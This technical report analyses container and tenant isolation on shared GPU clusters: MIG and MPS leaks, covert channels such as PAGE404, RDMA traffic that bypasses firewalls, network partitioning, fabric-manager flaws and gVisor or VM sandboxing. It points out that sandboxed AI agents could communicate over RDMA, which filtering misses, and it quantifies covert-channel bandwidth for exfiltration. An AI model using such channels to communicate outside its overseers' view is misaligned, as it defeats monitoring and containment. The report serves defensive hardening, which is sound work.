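Having the driver check data from the GPU would address the host takeover most directly. The driver would first copy each message into memory that the GPU can't change, then check every size and position in the copy before using it. If the driver checked first, a compromised GPU could alter the message after the check, much as malicious images did with file paths in the Container Toolkit. These checks would help on every GPU that uses the driver, whatever type of memory it has and however an attacker gained control of it.

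The checks would also take work to get right. Lin and colleagues found the dozens of unsafe places by hand, which suggests that there are others. Some parts of the driver already had checks, but only in debug builds, not in the versions NVIDIA released. Moving the driver out of the kernel, as Metzger and colleagues did with Arm's driver, would limit the harm if NVIDIA missed a check.

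## What tenants sharing one GPU can learn about each other

A tenant can learn about its neighbours on a GPU by timing its own work, without corrupting memory or taking over the driver. How much it can learn depends on how the operator divides the GPU. NVIDIA offers three methods: time-slicing, MPS and MIG. All three normally stop one tenant from reading another's memory, but they differ in how well they contain crashes and how much one tenant's work affects the speed of another's.

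### Time-slicing, MPS and MIG

By default, programs share a GPU through time-slicing. Each program gets a GPU context, which NVIDIA's *Concepts* compares to a CPU process, and the GPU runs the contexts in turn. Each context has its own address space, and an error in one normally leaves the others running.

When jobs share a GPU through time-slicing, one job can use up memory that its neighbours need, but it can't normally read what they store. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that time-sliced jobs have no memory or fault isolation, while Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* states that their address spaces and errors are separate, but that nothing limits how much memory each job takes. NVIDIA is probably comparing time-slicing with MIG, which enforces the separation in hardware.

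MPS runs several programs at the same time by combining their work in one shared context, which helps when a single program can't keep the GPU busy. The programs still have separate address spaces. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, an MPS server normally accepts programs from only one user. NVIDIA warns that its multi-user mode removes isolation between users.

MIG divides the hardware itself. An A100 can have up to seven instances, each with its own processor cores, memory and share of the L2 cache (fast memory that the whole GPU otherwise shares). NVIDIA tells cloud providers that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". Instances come in only a few fixed sizes, though, and operators can change them only when the GPU is idle. Operators can also use time-slicing or MPS inside a MIG instance, but tenants who share that instance then have only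 the weaker separation those methods provide.

| Method | Memory | Faults | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate address spaces, no limit on use | Mostly separate | Tenants wait for each other |
| MPS | Separate address spaces, optional limits | One program's fault can stop all the others | Tenants compete for the same cores and cache |
| MIG | Separate memory of a fixed size | Separate | Mostly separate, with some leaks |

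### Crashes under MPS

Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Guardian* that MPS contained faults poorly. When one program tried to use memory outside its own allocation, the GPU blocked the access, but the MPS server and every other program using it stopped too, and those programs lost their work. The researchers concluded that MPS was suitable only for programs that cooperate.

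According to NVIDIA, a fatal fault on one GPU also stops the programs on a second GPU if one program is using both.

Pavlidakis and colleagues built Guardian, which gave each application a block of GPU memory and rewrote the applications' GPU code so that every access stayed inside the right block. Block sizes were powers of two, so keeping an access inside its block took only two quick instructions. AI frameworks such as PyTorch ran 9% slower on average with this protection. Guardian didn't try to prevent leaks through timing.

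Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, traced how these faults spread. They identified 19 fault scenarios, 14 of which occur when the GPU can't resolve a memory address. Such faults made up 94% of those in an earlier study of H100 GPUs. The open-source UVM module handles them, so the team could change it to redirect the bad access to a dummy page and stop only the program at fault. The other five go through NVIDIA's closed firmware. For those, the team kept a program on standby, which restored full speed in 355 milliseconds in one test.

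NVIDIA has since fixed part of the problem. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* explains that, from driver version r610, MPS can contain some faults if the operator reserves a fixed set of cores for each program. Programs then can't borrow each other's idle cores, and NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that every fault will be contained. Guardian's finding therefore still applies to MPS in its usual configuration. A hostile tenant could deliberately cause such faults repeatedly, but would learn nothing about its neighbours from them.

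### Side channels and covert channels

Learning about a neighbour requires a side channel, an unintended effect of one program's work that another program can measure. For example, a program's memory accesses may slow down whenever its neighbour is busy. A covert channel uses the same kind of effect to send messages. The sender causes slowdowns in a pattern, which the receiver decodes. Covert channels are easier to build than side channels because both sides cooperate.

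GPUs without MIG have many such channels. With time-slicing, a program can measure how long it waits for its next turn. Under MPS, programs from different clients may run on the same core. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) demonstrated covert channels between two processes on one core through the circuits that load data from memory. The usable bandwidth of these channels grew with each GPU generation from the V100 to the H100.

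MIG closes many of these channels by giving each tenant its own cores and cache. But in 2024 *Veiled Pathways* reported covert channels between MIG instances, including one that used changes in the GPU memory's operating frequency.

A later attack used the L2 cache, which MIG is supposed to separate. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, confirmed that one instance on an H100 can't push another's data out of the cache. However, memory barriers, which force memory operations to finish in order, slowed certain reads in every instance. The driver triggers a barrier each time a program launches a calculation, so a spy can observe the timing of a neighbour's launches. The researchers used this timing to identify language models and estimate their numbers of input and output tokens (pieces of text).

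NVIDIA also presents MIG as a basis for confidential computing, but Gu and colleagues couldn't test the two together because NVIDIA hadn't released the necessary driver.

### PAGE404

*PAGE404*, published in October 2026 by Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, describes two further leaks between MIG instances on the GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI. The tenants had separate containers and MIG instances but shared the host's driver, and the spying tenant had only an ordinary user's rights.

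GPU programs on a GH200 can read the host's main memory directly over NVLink-C2C, a fast link between the CPU and GPU. Reading the GPU's own memory is faster, so the chip counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory. When a count reaches 256, the chip notifies the driver, which moves the heavily used page to the GPU. A program can tell that its page has moved because reading it takes less time.

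The chip has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and MIG doesn't divide them between tenants. When a set is full, a newly used region takes over a counter from an older one, and the older region's count has to start again. One tenant can stop another tenant's page from moving by using enough memory to reset its count. In the covert channel, the sender does this to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0, and the receiver checks whether its page moved on time. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors when it used two sets of counters.

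The other leak comes from the driver, which handles page moves in the same queue as the tenants' page faults. It may also have to wait while other operations, such as allocating or freeing memory, hold locks it needs. A spy can keep triggering page moves and measure the delays, which grow when another tenant keeps the driver busy. As a covert channel, this carried about 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but it worked in only about half of the runs because the sender couldn't fully control how busy the driver was.

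The researchers also used both leaks as side channels. They recorded the patterns that known programs caused, trained a classifier on them, and tested whether it could recognise the same programs in new recordings.

| Victim's workload | Leak | Number of candidates | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sample programs | Driver delays | 25 | About 94% |
| Language models | Driver delays | 20 | About 94% |
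| CPU benchmarks | Driver delays | 25 | About 89% |
| GPU benchmark programs | Counters | 10 | About 95% |

Random guessing would be right 4% to 10% of the time, so both leaks carry information. But the spy only had to choose from a short list of programs it had already studied. When the researchers trained the classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, its accuracy in identifying language models fell to 72%. For the counter test, they also had to modify the victim programs to use main memory in a way the counters could track.

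The spy could tell the CPU benchmarks apart, which is surprising because the victim didn't use the GPU at all. The researchers attribute this to a lock that Linux takes when a program changes its memory layout. But each process has its own lock, so one tenant shouldn't be able to delay another this way. General competition for the host's processor seems a more likely cause.

In the last test, the spy estimated how much text a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. It measured the total time taken by the prompt and the answer, although the researchers describe this as estimating prompt length. The prompts were 8 to 18 tokens long, while the answers ranged from 9 to 128, so most of the variation came from the answers.

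The test was also easy in other ways. It used 20 prompts and one small model, Gemma 3 1B, which handled one request at a time and took about 40 seconds to write 128 tokens. At that speed, 4.6 tokens take about 1.4 seconds. A server that wrote 100 tokens per second would produce 140 tokens in that time, so a spy with equally precise timing would learn little. Servers that process many users' requests together would make the signal even harder to read.

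### The dispute with NVIDIA

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it doesn't consider them a security issue. It called the leakage coarse and said that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need the attacker and victim to share a physical link. They added that tenants on separate GH200 chips in the same machine could still delay each other through the driver.

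The researchers are right about the link, because the leaks come from the counters and the driver rather than from competition for NVLink. NVIDIA has a stronger case that the leaked information is coarse. The demonstrated attacks pick a program from a list or estimate a length, and none recovers a prompt, an answer or a model's weights. The paper's peer reviewers similarly wrote that recovering a model's input or output would have made the paper stronger. The researchers think a refined attack could estimate, to within 5%, how often a victim accessed a region of memory, but they leave this to future work.

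Still, a coarse leak can matter to some tenants. A company might not mind its neighbour learning that it runs a popular open model, but a government team might want to hide which models it tests and when. NVIDIA also promises that one MIG client can't affect another's work, with no exception for small effects. NVIDIA handled *Behind Bars* more cautiously, asking Gu and colleagues to delay publication by three months.

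A full fix would need changes to both hardware and software. *PAGE404* proposes giving each MIG instance its own counters and preventing one tenant's requests from slowing the driver for others. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs give each tenant a separate guest driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support them on Arm machines such as the GH200. They may not be enough on other machines, since *PAGE404* cites a later attack, MIGraine, that showed leaks between MIG instances even when each was a separate virtual GPU.

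### How much could pass through

At 8,500 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds. At a 1.5% error rate, about four of the bits would arrive wrong, but the sender could repeat the key many times within a second. Sending a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, or 1.12 trillion bits, would take 4.2 years of uninterrupted transmission. Compressing each weight to four bits would cut that to about a year.

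The channel is therefore a serious risk for passwords and keys, but a poor way to steal a large model. These rates also apply only when the sender cooperates and already has the secret, so a spy can't read an unwilling neighbour's data at 8,500 bits per second. A more realistic danger is that a malicious software package in a job without network access could pass a key to the attacker's own job on the same GPU, and that job could then send it out.

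### Leaking and escaping

None of these leaks is a container escape. A side channel lets a tenant observe some of what its neighbour does, but not change the neighbour's data or take control of the host, as a Rowhammer attack can. A side channel could still help an attacker decide which neighbour to attack by other means. A covert channel lets two jobs communicate against the operator's wishes but gives neither any new rights.

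Giving each tenant a whole GPU stops leaks through shared cores, memory barriers and access counters, and stops crashes from spreading between tenants under MPS. The access counters can keep their values after a program ends only while another program is using the GPU. The driver clears them when a program starts on an idle GPU, so the next tenant can't read old counts.

Giving each tenant a whole GPU may not stop the leak through driver delays, because the tenants still share a driver. The CPU benchmark result also suggests a spy could learn something about a tenant on another GPU. *PAGE404* reports no experiment with tenants on separate GH200 chips, however, so the size of this leak is unknown. The leak could matter on Isambard-AI, where different users' jobs can share a node.

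Links between GPUs can leak data too. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated a covert channel between two GPUs over NVLink that carried about 70,000 bits per second, roughly eight times as fast as PAGE404's. At that rate, sending the 70-billion-weight model would take about six months. This kind of attack has to saturate the link, which is harder on newer, faster links. It also fails if untrusted tenants never share NVLink. NVIDIA says they don't, but the operator has to ensure this.

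Giving each tenant a whole node stops all of these leaks, because no other tenant's job is using the same GPUs, links or driver at the time.

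## The network stack that containers share with the host

A tenant with a whole node to itself still shares the network with the rest of the cluster. Jobs that span several nodes rely on that network throughout their run because their GPUs keep exchanging partial results.

An ordinary container has its own network namespace and a virtual interface that connects it to the host. Every packet passes through the host's kernel, where the operator can route, filter or record it. At supercomputer speeds, the kernel has little time for this. A 200-gigabit-per-second network card sending standard 1,500-byte packets handles almost 17 million per second, or one every 60 nanoseconds. Larger packets and extra processor cores help, but *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) reports that virtual container networks are still usually too slow for high-performance computing.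 Multi-node jobs therefore use RDMA, in which the kernel sets up the connection but doesn't carry the data.

### An RDMA transfer, step by step

A program sets up an RDMA connection much as it sends a command to a GPU. It opens a device file and asks the network card's kernel driver for a queue pair, which has one queue for sending and one for receiving. On InfiniBand, a fast network common on AI clusters, the file has a name such as /dev/infiniband/uverbs0, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Userspace verbs access*.

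The program then registers the memory it will use. The kernel pins this memory, keeping it at a fixed physical address so that the card can find it, and the driver configures the card to allow certain kinds of access. Linux limits how much memory an unprivileged process can pin. The program on the other machine registers its own memory in the same way, and the two programs exchange the addresses and access keys they need.

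The kernel makes no checks after this point. To send data, the program adds a request to its queue and notifies the card by writing to a hardware register that the driver has mapped into the program's memory, which needs no system call. The card checks its own tables and moves the data. In a one-sided transfer, a program can read or write the registered memory of a program on another machine without involving that machine's processor.

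The card still enforces the permissions, so a program can't read arbitrary remote memory. The kernel also records which process owns each queue and never gives programs kernel memory addresses, but the kernel doesn't check individual transfers. Friese and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to add protection at that level, neither of which focused on containers. In 2020, sRDMA used programmable network cards to encrypt and authenticate messages, and in 2022, Bedrock used programmable switches to block packets from unregistered connections.

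### Why firewalls and namespaces miss this traffic

The host's firewall can filter only packets that the kernel handles, and RDMA packets bypass the kernel. Watson and colleagues explain that Kubernetes network policies have the same gap because they apply only to ordinary internet traffic. An operator could block all of a container's ordinary connections, and the container could still exchange data with another container over RDMA. Anyone trying to stop AI agents in separate sandboxes from communicating would have to block RDMA between them too.

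A network namespace can limit which containers open an RDMA device, but it can't filter what they send through it. Pandit's Linux manual page *rdma-system(8)* (2017) describes two modes. In shared mode, every network namespace on the host can use every RDMA device, so giving a container a private namespace doesn't restrict its access to them. In exclusive mode, each device belongs to a single namespace. Administrators should choose exclusive mode before creating any namespaces, because the mode can't be changed while other namespaces are active.

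The simplest control is to withhold the RDMA device file. A job that runs on one node doesn't normally need it.

### Direct transfers to and from GPU memory

Most of the data in an AI job is in GPU memory, and the host would normally have to copy it to main memory before the network card could send it. GPUDirect RDMA avoids this copy by letting the network card read and write GPU memory directly over PCI Express, the bus that connects devices inside a machine.

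NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) explains how this works. The communication library calls the CUDA library to check whether an address belongs to the GPU. If it does, NVIDIA's kernel driver pins the memory and gives its location to the network card's driver. For InfiniBand cards, a module named nvidia-peermem connects the two drivers, according to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*. Pinning GPU memory can take milliseconds, so libraries often leave it pinned and repeat transfers without going through the kernel.

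The NVIDIA driver and the network driver both run in the host's kernel and must coordinate when the network card's access to GPU memory ends. When a program exits or frees its GPU memory, NVIDIA's driver signals the network driver to stop using that memory. An error in this process could leave the card reading or writing memory that now belongs to another user. Some NVIDIA drivers from the 515 to 535 branches had a race condition in this process that could make the kernel dereference a null pointer, which normally causes a crash. NVIDIA fixed it in versions 525.105.17 and 535.14.

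GPUDirect RDMA may also conflict with the IOMMU's role in protecting the host. NVIDIA recommends using the IOMMU to limit Rowhammer attacks on the host, but its *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* states that the IOMMU must either be off or leave all addresses unchanged. If it leaves addresses unchanged, a device can normally reach all of main memory. The same guide mentions functions for platforms where devices use different addresses, so the conflict may not arise on every machine. Operators with vulnerable workstation cards should check that the IOMMU still restricts the GPU once GPUDirect RDMA is on.

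### What a cluster container receives

A container for multi-node jobs typically gets the host's network namespace, the RDMA device files and the host's communication libraries, such as those Isambard-AI mounts under /host/. It therefore has far more access to the network than an isolated container.

| | Isolated container | Typical cluster container |
|---|---|---|
| Network interfaces | One virtual interface | All of the host's |
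| Services open only to the host itself | Out of reach | Within reach |
| Ordinary traffic | The operator can filter each container separately | Mostly follows the host's rules |
| RDMA | No device file | Direct access to the card |
| Communication libraries | From the image | From the host |

The communication libraries, like the GPU driver libraries, add little risk. Sharing the host's network namespace is more serious because some services accept only local connections and trust all of them, including those from programs in the container.

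Operators can share the RDMA device without sharing the network namespace. On Isambard-AI's Kubernetes service, each container has its own namespace, a filtered interface for ordinary traffic, and the device file for the fast network. The firewall does not filter the RDMA traffic, so another mechanism has to control it.

### Who enforces separation on the network

Every InfiniBand packet carries a 16-bit partition key that identifies its partition, the group of machines it belongs to, according to Oracle. A central program called the subnet manager assigns partitions to each port, and the switches and network cards enforce them. NVIDIA says that full members of a partition can communicate with all its members, but limited members can communicate only with full members.

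The membership level matters because every card and switch also belongs to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses. If an operator made every tenant's machine a full member of that partition, tenants could communicate through it even if their other partitions were separate.

According to *NVIDIA Quantum InfiniBand Automates Security for 10K GPUs*, Quantum Zeitgeist's summary of NVIDIA's claims, a machine can't assign itself to a partition, and only the subnet manager and the hardware can use the key that protects a port's settings. An attacker who took over a host's kernel should therefore be confined to the partitions already assigned to that host, but on a node with several tenants, those could include every tenant's partitions.

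This protection depends on careful configuration. Oracle says that InfiniBand needed additional controls to withstand tenants with root access. In June 2026, NVIDIA introduced security profiles that configure partitions and management keys automatically. The company says this setup used to take hours or days.

Slingshot, the network in Isambard-AI, labels each virtual network with a virtual network identifier (VNI). The host's kernel driver keeps records, called CXI services, of who may use which VNIs. Slurm can create a record for each job to serve as its credential. The driver checks this record when a program sets up a connection, and the network card adds the VNI to every packet the program sends. If the operator has turned on enforcement, the switches deliver packets only within the same virtual network.

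An attacker who controls the kernel could bypass the driver's check and use any VNI available to that host's card. Whether the attacker could also claim other VNIs depends on whether the switches keep their own list of permitted cards. Neither Friese and colleagues nor Watson and colleagues tested this.

Many InfiniBand and Ethernet cards can appear as several devices, called virtual functions. An operator can give each container its own virtual function, with separate queues and memory permissions. Slingshot cards don't currently support this.

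| Control | Who sets it | What enforces it | Can a compromised host kernel defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand partition key | Subnet manager | Switches and network cards | Only within the host's own partitions, if the operator has secured the network |
| Slingshot VNI | Slurm or a Kubernetes service | Switches and network cards | Within the VNIs its card may use, and perhaps beyond |
| Per-job credential on Slingshot | Slurm or another root service | The host's kernel driver | Yes, on that host |
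| Virtual function | The host's driver | The network card | Yes, on that host |

Unlike namespaces and kernel drivers, controls in the network can therefore still limit an attacker who has escaped a container and taken over its host. But they don't protect the other tenants on that host, whose memory and network connections the attacker already controls.

### Separate networks for containers on Slingshot

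Slingshot's original access check relied on Linux user and group numbers, so someone who is root inside a container can switch to any user number there and pass the check as another user. The driver could look up the user's real number on the host instead, but this doesn't help on Kubernetes, which runs every container under the same host account.

Friese and colleagues made the driver check the container's network namespace, which a program inside the container can't change. A plug-in creates a CXI service for each container before it starts and deletes it afterwards. The system also waits 30 seconds before giving a released VNI to a new job, so that a container that is slow to shut down can't end up on another tenant's network.

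The team tested this on two nodes with Arm processors. Network speed and latency stayed within 1% of the results without the new check, which is within the normal variation between runs. The median time to start a job rose by 3.5% when the team submitted jobs gradually and by 1.6% when it submitted 500 at once.

Watson and colleagues reproduced the design on Isambard-AI's GH200 nodes. Containers with the same VNI could communicate on one node or across two, and lost contact when the researchers changed the VNI on one side. In another test, a third container using a victim's VNI and service number could not listen in because it was in the wrong network namespace. This is good evidence that the check works against code confined to a container, but the researchers call it only a preliminary penetration test.

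Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds between Kubernetes containers and 2.22 microseconds outside Kubernetes. Turning VNI isolation on or off made no difference, and large messages still reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second. Watson and colleagues attribute the extra delay to crossing the network namespace boundary. That explanation is puzzling because the traffic bypasses the kernel. Friese and colleagues found no such delay, so some other difference in software or settings may be responsible.

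The team also served Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, across two nodes. Its isolated set-up produced about three times as many tokens per second as one that followed BriCS's standard instructions. The same set-up was also fast without isolation, so isolation probably didn't cause the improvement, but it clearly didn't slow the service much.

To mount the host's network libraries in their prototype, Watson and colleagues had to run jobs in a Kubernetes namespace that permits privileged containers. They acknowledge that this creates a broad attack surface and undermines the cluster's isolation. A user who could start a fully privileged container there might be able to take over the host and bypass the new network check.

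Each card also supports only three of these services for users at a time, so a node can run at most three isolated containers that each use all its cards. The program that gives containers access to the cards has had no development activity for over a year. The changes to the driver and libraries are being added to version 14 of HPE's Slingshot software, which should make the design easier to maintain.

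### How one tenant can slow another

Separate virtual functions or partitions don't stop tenants from competing for resources inside a network card. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) gave two containers separate virtual functions on an NVIDIA BlueField-3 card. When one container flooded the card with small requests, the other's bandwidth fell from 26.6 to 1.6 gigabits per second.

In another test, three victims with six, three and one queue pairs started with 15.9, 8.0 and 2.7 gigabits per second. Each received about 2.7 gigabits per second per queue pair, so the card seems to divide bandwidth by queue pair rather than by tenant. A tenant could therefore take a larger share by opening more queue pairs. All three victims lost more than 90% of their bandwidth during the attack.

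A card can also run short of memory to track connections. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MTRDMA*, tested a ConnectX-6 card, which has about two megabytes of fast memory for this data. After a neighbour opened 100 queue pairs, a victim's bandwidth fell from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second. The neighbour's connection data had displaced the victim's from the card's memory, so the card had to keep reloading the victim's data from the host. Lack of bandwidth wasn't the cause, because the link was carrying only about 38 of its 100 gigabits per second.

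These attacks disrupt work without exposing data. They could waste a lot of GPU time on an AI cluster, because GPUs in a large training job often wait for one another and a single slow node can delay the rest.

Linux can cap the number of RDMA objects a container creates, but a single cap covers several kinds of object. Wang and colleagues added separate limits for each kind by intercepting requests in the library that programs use to create connections. In one test, this reduced the victim's loss from 94.5% to 0.08%. The check runs inside the tenant's own program, so a hostile tenant can bypass it and be limited only by the kernel's combined cap. Wang and colleagues therefore describe it as a way to contain resource use rather than as a security boundary.

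The method also requires all tenants combined to use fewer than about 50 to 100 queue pairs per port. Wang and colleagues tested it with 256 tenants, but under that limit most of them couldn't have even one queue pair each if they shared a port.

### When isolation blocks the fast path

Namespaces can also interfere with communication within a single job. CIQ's *Workaround for Communication Issue with MPI Apps & Apptainer without Setuid* (2023) examines "Permission denied" errors that appeared after Apptainer 1.1.0 switched its default from a setuid-root program to user namespaces.

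MPI jobs often start several processes on each node. Each process started its own Apptainer container with its own user namespace. Processes on the same node normally exchange data through shared memory, but two of the fast methods require one process to access another's files or memory, which Linux treats much like attaching a debugger. Linux allows this only within the same user namespace or one below it, so the processes couldn't use these methods.

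One test worked for messages up to 8,192 bytes and failed at the next size. The communication library used an older form of shared memory for small messages, then switched to direct copying between processes, which the namespaces blocked. Turning off the two methods avoided the failure, but the processes then used the older shared memory, which needs an extra copy, or sent data through the network card even though they were on the same machine. In August 2023, the library's developers added code that detects separate namespaces and makes the same change automatically.

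Here the boundary slowed the job without protecting anyone, since all the job's processes belonged to the same user. If all of a job's processes on a node run in one Apptainer instance, they share a user namespace and can use the fast path again. Operators can still keep separate namespaces between jobs, where they are useful.

### Flaws in the fabric manager

Switches and network cards can enforce only the partitions they receive. On many InfiniBand clusters, administrators define these partitions in NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which sends them to the hardware. NVIDIA states that its cluster-management software's partition guarantees depend on UFM and the subnet manager being properly secured.

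On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed several flaws in UFM Enterprise. The most serious, CVE-2026-24170, was an authentication flaw in the web interface that could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. *NVIDIA Security Updates Fix UFM and DGX Spark Flaws* (Do Son, 2026) gives the authentication flaw's severity as 8.8 and describes other flaws in UFM's user management and diagnostic tools.

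The public description of CVE-2026-24170 refers to an authenticated user, but according to the severity data in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026), an attacker needs no privileges. This matters because a job on a compute node wouldn't normally have a UFM account. Operators would be wise to assume the attack doesn't require one.

CVE-2026-24169, a flaw in the interface for managing plug-ins, could let a user with low privileges inject code, according to stack.watch's *Low-Priv Auth Code Injection in NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Plugin API* (2026). Another flaw, CVE-2026-24166, involved a cryptographic key built into the software. An attacker needed local access to exploit it, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Hard-Coded Key in Session Mgmt Exposes Privileges* (2026). Do Son reports no confirmed attacks using any of the flaws.

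An attacker who took over UFM could probably add a machine to another tenant's partition, and the switches would then enforce the attacker's settings. This wouldn't immediately expose the tenant's memory, because the network cards would still check permissions for each registered region. But it would remove the main barrier between the two tenants' machines.

NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, which assigns tenants' machines to partitions through UFM, had flaws too. On 22 September, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws, all fixed in version 2.0. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that one, a set of login credentials built into the software, had a severity of 9.8. NVIDIA also released fixes for its BlueField and ConnectX network cards in July, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026).

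Operators can fix the UFM flaws by installing NVIDIA's updates. They can also reduce the risk from future flaws by keeping UFM on a management network that compute nodes can't reach. The two most serious UFM flaws require access to an adjacent network, and a container that shares its host's network namespace can usually connect to anything the host can.

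## What driver proxies, virtual machines and whole-node allocation protect

Operators who don't want to rely on a shared kernel and driver can strengthen isolation by filtering the commands that containers send to the driver, giving each tenant a separate kernel and driver in a virtual machine, or reserving a whole node for one tenant at a time. They can also run untrusted code without a GPU and let it send requests to a model server.

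### How gVisor forwards GPU commands

A driver proxy receives a container's GPU commands and forwards only permitted ones to the host's kernel driver. gVisor, whose proxy is called nvproxy, runs each container on top of the sentry, an ordinary process that does much of the work of a Linux kernel. The sentry handles the container's system calls and uses the host's kernel only for what it can't do itself.

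The sentry can't operate a GPU, so nvproxy has to pass GPU commands to the host driver. Each time a program opens a GPU device file, nvproxy opens the real file on the host. gVisor requires a separate open host file each time because the driver uses open files to keep different programs' objects apart.

When the program issues an ioctl, gVisor intercepts it and nvproxy checks whether it supports the request. Unlike a seccomp filter, nvproxy also reads the structure that specifies the command or object type. It rejects any command it doesn't implement.

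nvproxy then copies the structure, and any others it points to, into the sentry's memory. It replaces the program's memory addresses and file numbers with the sentry's own, issues the ioctl to the host's driver and copies the results back to the program.

This copying should also block some race conditions, because a hostile program can't change the sentry's copy while the driver is reading it.

Most of a job's data never passes through nvproxy, because programs use GPU memory directly. gVisor's *GPU Support* therefore describes the overhead as negligible for programs that spend most of their time on the GPU, although it gives no measurements. Programs that make many small system calls, for example to read many small files, may slow down more. Google Cloud recommends small virtual machines over gVisor for such programs.

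### What nvproxy blocks and what it lets through

gVisor's developers built the list of permitted commands by running many GPU programs and recording what they needed. nvproxy offers only the GPU files, the general control file and the main memory-management file. It leaves out the files for display functions and for managing MIG partitions. By default, it also allows only the driver features for computing and monitoring, and operators have to turn on graphics and video separately.

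A container with nvproxy keeps most of gVisor's protection against ordinary Linux flaws. The gVisor project cites the example of CVE-2022-0185, a kernel flaw that attackers reach through system calls for namespaces and privileges. gVisor's sentry handles those calls itself, and seccomp filters prevent even a compromised sentry from making them to the host. AI programs depend on many third-party libraries, so this protection is useful even if the GPU driver remains exposed.

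nvproxy is much weaker against flaws in NVIDIA's driver. It blocks an attack through an unsupported command, but forwards an attack through a supported one. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, an attacker normally has to defeat both the sentry and the Linux restrictions around it to escape. A flaw in a forwarded GPU command gets past both layers at once, because both have to let that command through.

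The second layer is also less precise than the first, because it relies on seccomp filters. An attacker who took over the sentry could therefore send driver commands that nvproxy would have refused.

gVisor adds no hardware isolation and doesn't check the memory buffers that a GPU uses for DMA. It therefore offers little protection against an attack like GPUBreach, in which the GPU itself gives the driver false data. Its developers had made extra isolation between GPU programs an explicit non-goal in the original design. They noted that nvproxy could keep track of every driver object and check which program owns it, but left this as an option in case the driver's own separation proved inadequate.

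gVisor's public vulnerability record is a poor guide to how often GPU code could escape from it. The project assigns a CVE number only if a flaw is specific to gVisor. A driver flaw that works the same way in an ordinary container doesn't qualify, even if it also lets code escape from gVisor.

Running nvproxy can also slow down driver updates. gVisor's developers have to add support for each driver version separately, and by default gVisor doesn't run GPU programs on unsupported versions. An operator may therefore have to wait for a matching gVisor release before installing an urgent driver fix. Operators can force gVisor to treat an unsupported driver as an older one, but the developers don't support this.

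gVisor supports NVIDIA's container runtime only in its "legacy" mode. The newer CDI method avoids the code behind two serious flaws in the Container Toolkit, so an operator who adopts gVisor to protect a running container may have to start it in the riskier legacy mode.

*Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2024) describes a higher-level approach, API remoting, which intercepts a program's calls to GPU libraries and processes them elsewhere. The program then needs no access to the GPU's device files. But developers of these systems have to update their replacement libraries whenever the GPU frameworks change, and the tenant's code still runs on the GPU.

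### GPUs in Google's sandbox

Google offers gVisor as part of GKE Sandbox, a feature of its managed Kubernetes service. It supports common data-centre GPUs such as the A100, H100 and B200, but not the older V100 and P100, because they need NVIDIA's closed-source driver.

Google Cloud tells customers not to use GPU time-sharing with sandboxed containers, because the GPU isn't fully isolated between them. The sandbox also lacks some GPU features, including RDMA, though Google may add features for particular customers. The sandbox is therefore better suited to running a model on one machine than to training a large model across many.

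GKE Sandbox also offers Kata Containers, which put each Kubernetes pod (a group of containers that run together) in its own small virtual machine. These virtual machines can't use GPUs, so Google's customers have to choose between GPU access and a separate kernel for each pod.

GKE runs these pods on virtual machines, to which Google attaches GPUs by passthrough. An attacker who escaped gVisor through the NVIDIA driver would take over one of these virtual machines, which belongs to a single customer. A hypervisor would still separate the attacker from Google's other customers. But if the customer ran jobs for several of its own clients on that machine, the hypervisor would not protect those clients from one another.

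### A separate driver in each virtual machine

With passthrough, the NVIDIA kernel driver runs in the tenant's virtual machine instead of on the host. Before the virtual machine starts, the host detaches the GPU from any other driver and assigns it to VFIO, the Linux framework for giving devices to virtual machines. The hypervisor sets up the IOMMU and gives the guest access to the GPU's control registers. The guest then starts its own kernel and loads NVIDIA's driver as it would on a physical machine.

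A container in the guest sends its ioctls to the guest's driver. If a flaw in that driver lets the container take over the guest's kernel, the attacker controls the guest but not the host or any other tenant's virtual machine. This greatly limits the damage from most attacks on the kernel driver. Even GPUBreach should give the attacker only the guest's kernel, because the driver that accepts the false data runs there.

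In *Running AI Workloads in Hardware-Isolated Sandboxes with k0s and Kata Containers*, Ramhit describes how Kata runs ordinary Kubernetes jobs in virtual machines. The user names Kata as the runtime in the job's description. Kubernetes then calls Kata instead of runC, and Kata starts a virtual machine with fixed memory and a fixed number of processors. A small program inside the virtual machine starts the container. For GPU jobs, an additional component assigns a physical GPU to the virtual machine through VFIO.

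According to Ramhit, the virtual machine boots in 100 to 500 milliseconds. Google says its version without GPUs starts in one to two seconds. A guest with a GPU may take longer because it also has to load NVIDIA's driver. These delays hardly matter for a training job that runs for days, but they can matter for a service that starts a new sandbox for each request.

A Kata guest still communicates with the hypervisor and its simulated devices, so Ramhit overstates the protection when he writes that Kata reduces the host kernel's attack surface to effectively zero. He acknowledges that an attacker who exploits the hypervisor can take over the host.

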